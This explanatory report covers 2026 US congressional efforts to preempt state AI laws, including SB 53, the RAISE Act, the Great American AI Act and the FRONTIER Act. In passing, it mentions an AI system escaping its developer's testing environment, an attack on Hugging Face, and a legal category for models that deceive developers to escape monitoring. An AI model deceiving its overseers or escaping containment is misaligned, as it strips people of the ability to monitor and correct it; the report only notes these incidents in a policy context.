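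### SB 53 and the RAISE Act under subject-matter preemption

Blackburn's office described the preemption as based on subject matter, so it would displace only state AI laws in areas the package covered, according to Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws*.

The three parts her spokesperson named cover platforms' duties to minors, copies of people's voices and likenesses, and age verification. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover none of these, so both would have survived. The laws closest to Blackburn's causes, such as New York's 2024 law on minors' feeds and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, would have been most at risk. Subject-matter preemption attached to a package on children and deepfakes would have done nearly the reverse of the 2025 compromise, in which Cruz had agreed to exempt child-safety and likeness laws and block most others.

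It is hard to see why the White House would have wanted that bargain, since AI companies had complained most about state laws on how they develop models. The package may therefore also have covered frontier models. Blackburn's March draft included a federal program to evaluate them, and her December 2025 outline would have preempted state laws on how developers manage catastrophic risk. The Next Web's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (2026) reported that the June package included duties for frontier developers and a three-year limit, but it seems to have confused the package with the House members' draft, which Axios, its source, described separately.

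If Blackburn did include frontier models, the effect on the two state laws would have depended on how broadly the text defined the subject. A clause limited to government evaluation of models before release might have left most of SB 53 in force, because it requires companies to publish plans and report incidents. A clause covering catastrophic risk from frontier models would have preempted nearly all of both laws. California might have kept its whistleblower section by arguing that the section regulates employment.

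The effect of preemption would also have depended on whether states could set stricter rules than the federal one. If Congress set only a minimum, New York could have kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents even if the federal deadline was 15 days, but a single national standard would have overridden it. Loesel wrote on 17 June that the public still did not know how broad the preemption would be.

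### Reactions to the trade

Child-safety groups had the most to gain, but Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* reported that many were uncomfortable with preempting state laws. State legislatures had been far more productive than Congress on this subject. *Understanding the Debate Over Online Child Safety* (2026), an opinion article by Joel Thayer in the conservative Daily Signal, counted hundreds of online child-safety bills in 27 states in the first half of the year. A federal duty of care would have protected children in states that had passed nothing, but preemption might have removed some protections in the more active states.

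State attorneys general do not appear to have issued a joint response to the June talks, but their earlier letters suggest they would have worried about losing stronger state laws. In 2024, 32 of them asked Congress to pass KOSA and to guarantee that it would not preempt such laws. Blackburn could have satisfied them by making the federal child-safety rules a minimum that states could exceed, but the White House would then have gotten less preemption in return.

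Free-speech groups objected to the child-safety half of the bargain. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression warned that the bills together would "fundamentally change the internet as we know it". It argued that KOSA would let the Federal Trade Commission hold platforms responsible for lawful speech, and that age verification would in effect end anonymous use of the internet.

Loesel made similar arguments in more detail. Because KOSA does not define which design features cause anxiety or compulsive use, platforms would protect themselves by hiding lawful posts or putting them behind age checks. The app store bill would treat a weather app or a Bible app the same as a gambling app. Under the NO FAKES Act, a platform would have a reason to delete a disputed parody first, and the user would have to pay to get it restored. KOSA's ban on viewpoint-based enforcement addresses part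 of the first objection, but not the burden on adults of proving their age.

Some supporters of preemption also opposed the trade. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws in a separate bill while it kept working on the other bills. Ash Johnson, a senior policy manager there, said that pairing them "could sabotage the ongoing debate" on each. But Congress had refused twice in 2025 to preempt state laws when little was offered in exchange, so a separate bill had poor prospects too.

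Axios reported that the White House was divided over how much state law to preempt. Some officials wanted broad relief for AI companies, and a narrow deal would have disappointed them. But broad preemption would probably have driven away the child-safety groups the package was meant to attract.

### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had long supported preemption, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published their proposal on 4 June with two other Republicans and two other Democrats. They released the 269-page text, the Great American AI Act, as a discussion draft to collect comments before introducing a bill, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026).

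The draft took much of its frontier-safety section from state law. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a safety framework, and smaller frontier developers with more than $50 million would have to publish a report on each new model. Both would have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares these terms with the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

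Unlike SB 53, the draft did not require that anyone be harmed for an event to count as an incident, so it might have covered OpenAI's July attack on Hugging Face, which California officials decided was below SB 53's threshold. But the draft left out SB 53's category for models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring.

The draft's audit requirements also went further than the states'. Every six months, a large developer would have to hire a licensed outside organization to check its compliance and judge whether its precautions were adequate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would license the auditors and write rules on their conflicts of interest. The center would receive $100 million a year.

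Bullock thought these federal powers were worth having even though three states already had similar laws. Illinois lets companies choose and pay their own auditors, so auditors may compete to cause the least trouble, and the state has little ability to supervise them. He pointed out that xAI could comply with California's SB 53 by publishing a cursory framework. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards for these frameworks, but it was unclear whether it would do so under Howard Lutnick, who had generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns.

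### State laws on AI development

In exchange, the draft barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It exempted generally applicable laws, as well as rules on what happens after deployment, including how companies offer and use AI. The ban was much narrower than the 2025 moratorium, which covered almost any state regulation of AI.

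The draft most clearly targeted state frontier-safety laws. Trahan's office said it would "federalize" California's, New York's and Illinois's laws, and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal standards instead, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft itself did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. Her office also expected the draft to displace a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarking AI-generated content.

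Bullock argued that the clause would go further. The draft defined development to include training, fine-tuning (further training to adjust a model's behavior) and deciding whether a model is safe enough to deploy. Courts interpreting similar clauses have considered a state law's practical effect as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. Courts would probably also strike down a state rule that companies can realistically follow only by changing how they train a model.

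The draft could therefore have displaced some child-safety laws. Bullock's clearest example is a Texas law that explicitly forbids developing AI that impersonates a child while describing sexual conduct, or developing AI with the intent to produce child sexual abuse material. He was less sure about laws such as Idaho's on chatbots and minors, which apply to companies offering a chatbot but may in practice require them to retrain it.

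California's SB 243 would probably have stayed mostly in force. A company can remind a minor to take a break, or refer a user to a crisis service, without altering the model. It may also be able to block sexual images with a filter. A law barring chatbots from ever encouraging self-harm is more vulnerable to preemption, since a company might have to fine-tune the model to comply.

| Kind of state law | Blackburn's package | Great American AI Act |
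|---|---|---|
| Frontier-safety laws, such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Only if the package also regulated frontier models | Yes, for three years |
| Disclosure of training data | Probably not | Yes, for three years |
| Chatbot rules protecting minors | Possibly, depending on the federal rules | Possibly, if compliance requires retraining |
| Rules on minors' social media feeds | Possibly, unless states could exceed KOSA | Probably not |
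| Voice and likeness laws, such as the ELVIS Act | Probably, at least in part | Probably not |
| Generally applicable consumer law | Probably not | No |

Under the House draft, people worried about catastrophic risk would have lost state laws but gained federal audits and reporting. Child-safety groups might also have lost state laws, and the draft gave them almost nothing in return. Blackburn's package offered those groups KOSA, but they might have lost other state protections.

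### Objections to the House draft

Americans for Responsible Innovation campaigned against the draft before its release, running advertisements in Massachusetts that urged Trahan not to support a ban on state AI laws. Its president, Brad Carson, called the preemption a "generational mistake" and said it would turn minimum state standards into a federal maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. But he argued that a national law should protect people at least as much as the state laws it replaces, and said many state laws did far more on child safety and consumer protection.

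Bullock considered the draft's federal rules the best framework for frontier AI that anyone had publicly introduced, and he disagreed with critics who dismissed them. But he thought the draft as a whole would do more harm than good because of its preemption clause. He worried most about laws not yet written. He saw SB 53 and the RAISE Act as first steps, and thought states would probably want stronger laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 as models became more dangerous. The draft would prevent states from enforcing any of those laws that regulated AI development.

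He also found weaknesses in the federal rules. The draft protected whistleblowers only for reporting violations of federal law, which California law already covers, and not for reporting serious dangers that broke no law. Auditors could judge a company's precautions inadequate, but the draft did not clearly require the company to improve them.

He proposed replacing only the frontier-safety laws with equivalent federal requirements. He thought most AI safety groups would then support the bill or stay neutral, and that child-safety advocates would probably stop opposing it. His prediction fits what happened in 2025, when people with little interest in SB 1047 joined the opposition because the moratorium threatened laws on children and musicians.

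The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, labor and civil society groups opposed the bill. Neither sponsor seemed to have the support of party leaders. Axios thought Blackburn's talks showed that the draft was not the likely vehicle for AI policy in this Congress.

### The House child-safety package

Later in June, the leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee announced a compromise on their own child-safety package, the KIDS Act. The committee had approved an earlier version in March on a party-line vote, and its chairman, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, had then negotiated with Democrats.

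The package contained a version of KOSA without the duty of care. It required chatbots to disclose that they are not human, barred minors from using disappearing messages, and required pornography sites to verify ages, according to The Record. It also included a registry of data brokers and rules for video games.

Blackburn said that without a duty of care, technology companies would keep "putting profit before the safety of our children". The Record counted 76 senators who had supported a duty of care. Blackburn also said the White House had signaled support for it, which put the administration closer to the Senate than to House Republicans on the most important provision of her bill.

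The House package may have left states more authority than Blackburn's would have. It would override state child-safety rules weaker than the federal standard but let states adopt stricter ones, so California could require break reminders and suicide procedures in addition to the federal disclosure requirement. The Record also reported that the package allowed preemption of some state AI laws but did not identify them, so state chatbot laws may not have been fully protected. The reported provisions had no equivalent to the safety frameworks in SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

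A state attorney general might reasonably have wanted both the House's rule on stricter state laws and the Senate's duty of care. Thayer instead argued that Congress could ask states to give up authority only to the extent that it was willing to provide strong federal protections. By that standard, the House was right to leave room for the states, because its version of KOSA omitted the central duty of care.

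Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology objected that the package would encourage websites to check everyone's age, which would threaten privacy and access to lawful material. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP considered the package the technology proposal most likely to pass Congress, though he expected Senate Democrats to resist a version of KOSA without a duty of care.

By mid-July the House had passed the package, but the Senate does not appear to have done so since. Blackburn had little reason to accept a version without her main provision, and House leaders had shown little interest in her version. The two chambers had disagreed over the duty of care since the previous Congress, and preemption added another dispute.

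### The FRONTIER Act and the Senate talks

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a shorter bill based on the frontier-safety part of their draft. The sponsors presented it as a single national standard on catastrophic risk that would prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and cosponsor, cited an AI system's escape from its developer's testing environment that week.

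The bill moved some way toward Bullock's recommendation. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes its preemption as matched to the functions the federal law would take over. States could not impose new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risk from frontier AI. The sponsors' promise of a single national standard suggests that SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not stay in force, though the word "new" might suggest that they could. The preemption should not have affected state chatbot laws, since they do not deal with catastrophic risk.

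In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) acknowledged the improvement but still opposed the preemption. The draft's three-year limit had disappeared, so states would lose this power permanently. The loss would also be immediate, while the private auditing system meant to replace state oversight could take years to set up. ARI feared that loose drafting might extend the clause to patient and consumer safety laws. It also criticized the lack of a whistleblower channel.

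In return, the bill gave the federal government a power that no state had. The Commerce Department could order restrictions on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day for disobeying. A developer could demand a quick hearing, where the department would have to justify the order, and the developer could then go to court. These orders would be the only way the government could restrict a model because of such a risk, so it apparently could not have improvised with export controls again, as it did against Fable 5.

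In August, another cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, called for a September committee vote and for new language on containing models after the attack on Hugging Face, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. By then, attention was moving to the Senate.

In the Senate, Majority Leader Thune, Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would create a duty of care requiring AI developers to design their most advanced models to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws, but the senators had not published a text by mid-September, so it was unclear whether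 this meant all such laws or only those on catastrophic risk.

The bill used the same legal idea as KOSA but applied it to harms such as biological or nuclear attacks. A bill limited to those harms could justify replacing SB 53 but would give parents no reason to accept losing state chatbot laws. Cruz had canceled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child-safety legislation, so AI and child safety were also competing for the committee's time.

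*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that people following the talks considered this the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027. OpenAI urged Congress to act before it adjourned, even if the policy was imperfect. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models. The negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government should have.

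The optimism had faded by 16 September, when Everett and Gold's *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026) quoted John Kennedy, the Louisiana Republican, as saying that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterm elections and probably in the session after them. Congress does not appear to have passed any of these bills by early December.

### The November elections

On 3 November, Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the margins as 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. Blackburn won the governorship of Tennessee and is due to leave the Senate in January.

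The result means Republicans will no longer have the majorities to pass preemption by themselves in a reconciliation bill, as Cruz tried to do in 2025. Any preemption law in 2027 will need Democratic votes in both chambers, as well as Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Such a law is still possible. Trahan and Klobuchar were both willing to consider replacing state laws with federal duties, and even 56 Democratic senators will need four Republicans to end debate on most bills.

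Democrats also flipped six governorships, for a total of 30, took full control of six more state governments, and won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Lau and colleagues expected states to move faster than Congress on technology. Only states with Democratic governors have passed frontier-safety laws until now, so more states may follow. More such laws would give AI companies a stronger reason to want a national standard and give more state officials a law to defend.

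Blackburn is leaving the Senate, where she was the Republican who most closely connected child safety with preemption. As governor, she will be responsible for carrying out the kind of state laws she tried to protect in 2025, including the ELVIS Act.

### The defense bill for 2027

The outgoing Congress still has to finish the NDAA for fiscal 2027 before the new one meets in January. By mid-October, the House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

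In 2025, House Republican leaders looked for a way to put preemption into the defense bill. In 2026, senators tried to use that year's defense bill to pass child-safety measures without preemption. That summer, Chuck Grassley of Iowa and Dick Durbin of Illinois, the leaders of the Judiciary Committee, proposed adding the STOP CSAM Act, which would let victims sue companies for hosting sexual abuse images of children, and the DEFIANCE Act, on nonconsensual explicit deepfakes.

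By 17 November, the Senate's manager's amendment, a package of changes to the defense bill, included a bill by Hawley and Durbin (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). The bill would let more victims of abuse sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly facilitated the abuse, and would penalize certain platforms that fail to report child pornography. The Senate had passed the DEFIANCE Act separately in January, but the House had not yet passed it.

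These measures are much narrower than KOSA. They address sexual exploitation and abuse, and few legislators will defend a platform that assists in either. They don't require companies to redesign feeds that may cause anxiety or compulsive use, and they give families a right to sue without taking any power away from the states. This makes them easier to attach to a defense bill than Blackburn's package would have been, although the House still has to agree.

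As of early December, Congress does not appear to have released a final text of the defense bill or added a clause overriding state AI laws. Leaders could still add one, because they often settle the last provisions in private shortly before the final votes. For now, no federal statute overrides the frontier-safety laws of California, New York or Illinois. California's SB 53 remains enforceable, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, two days before the new Congress convenes.
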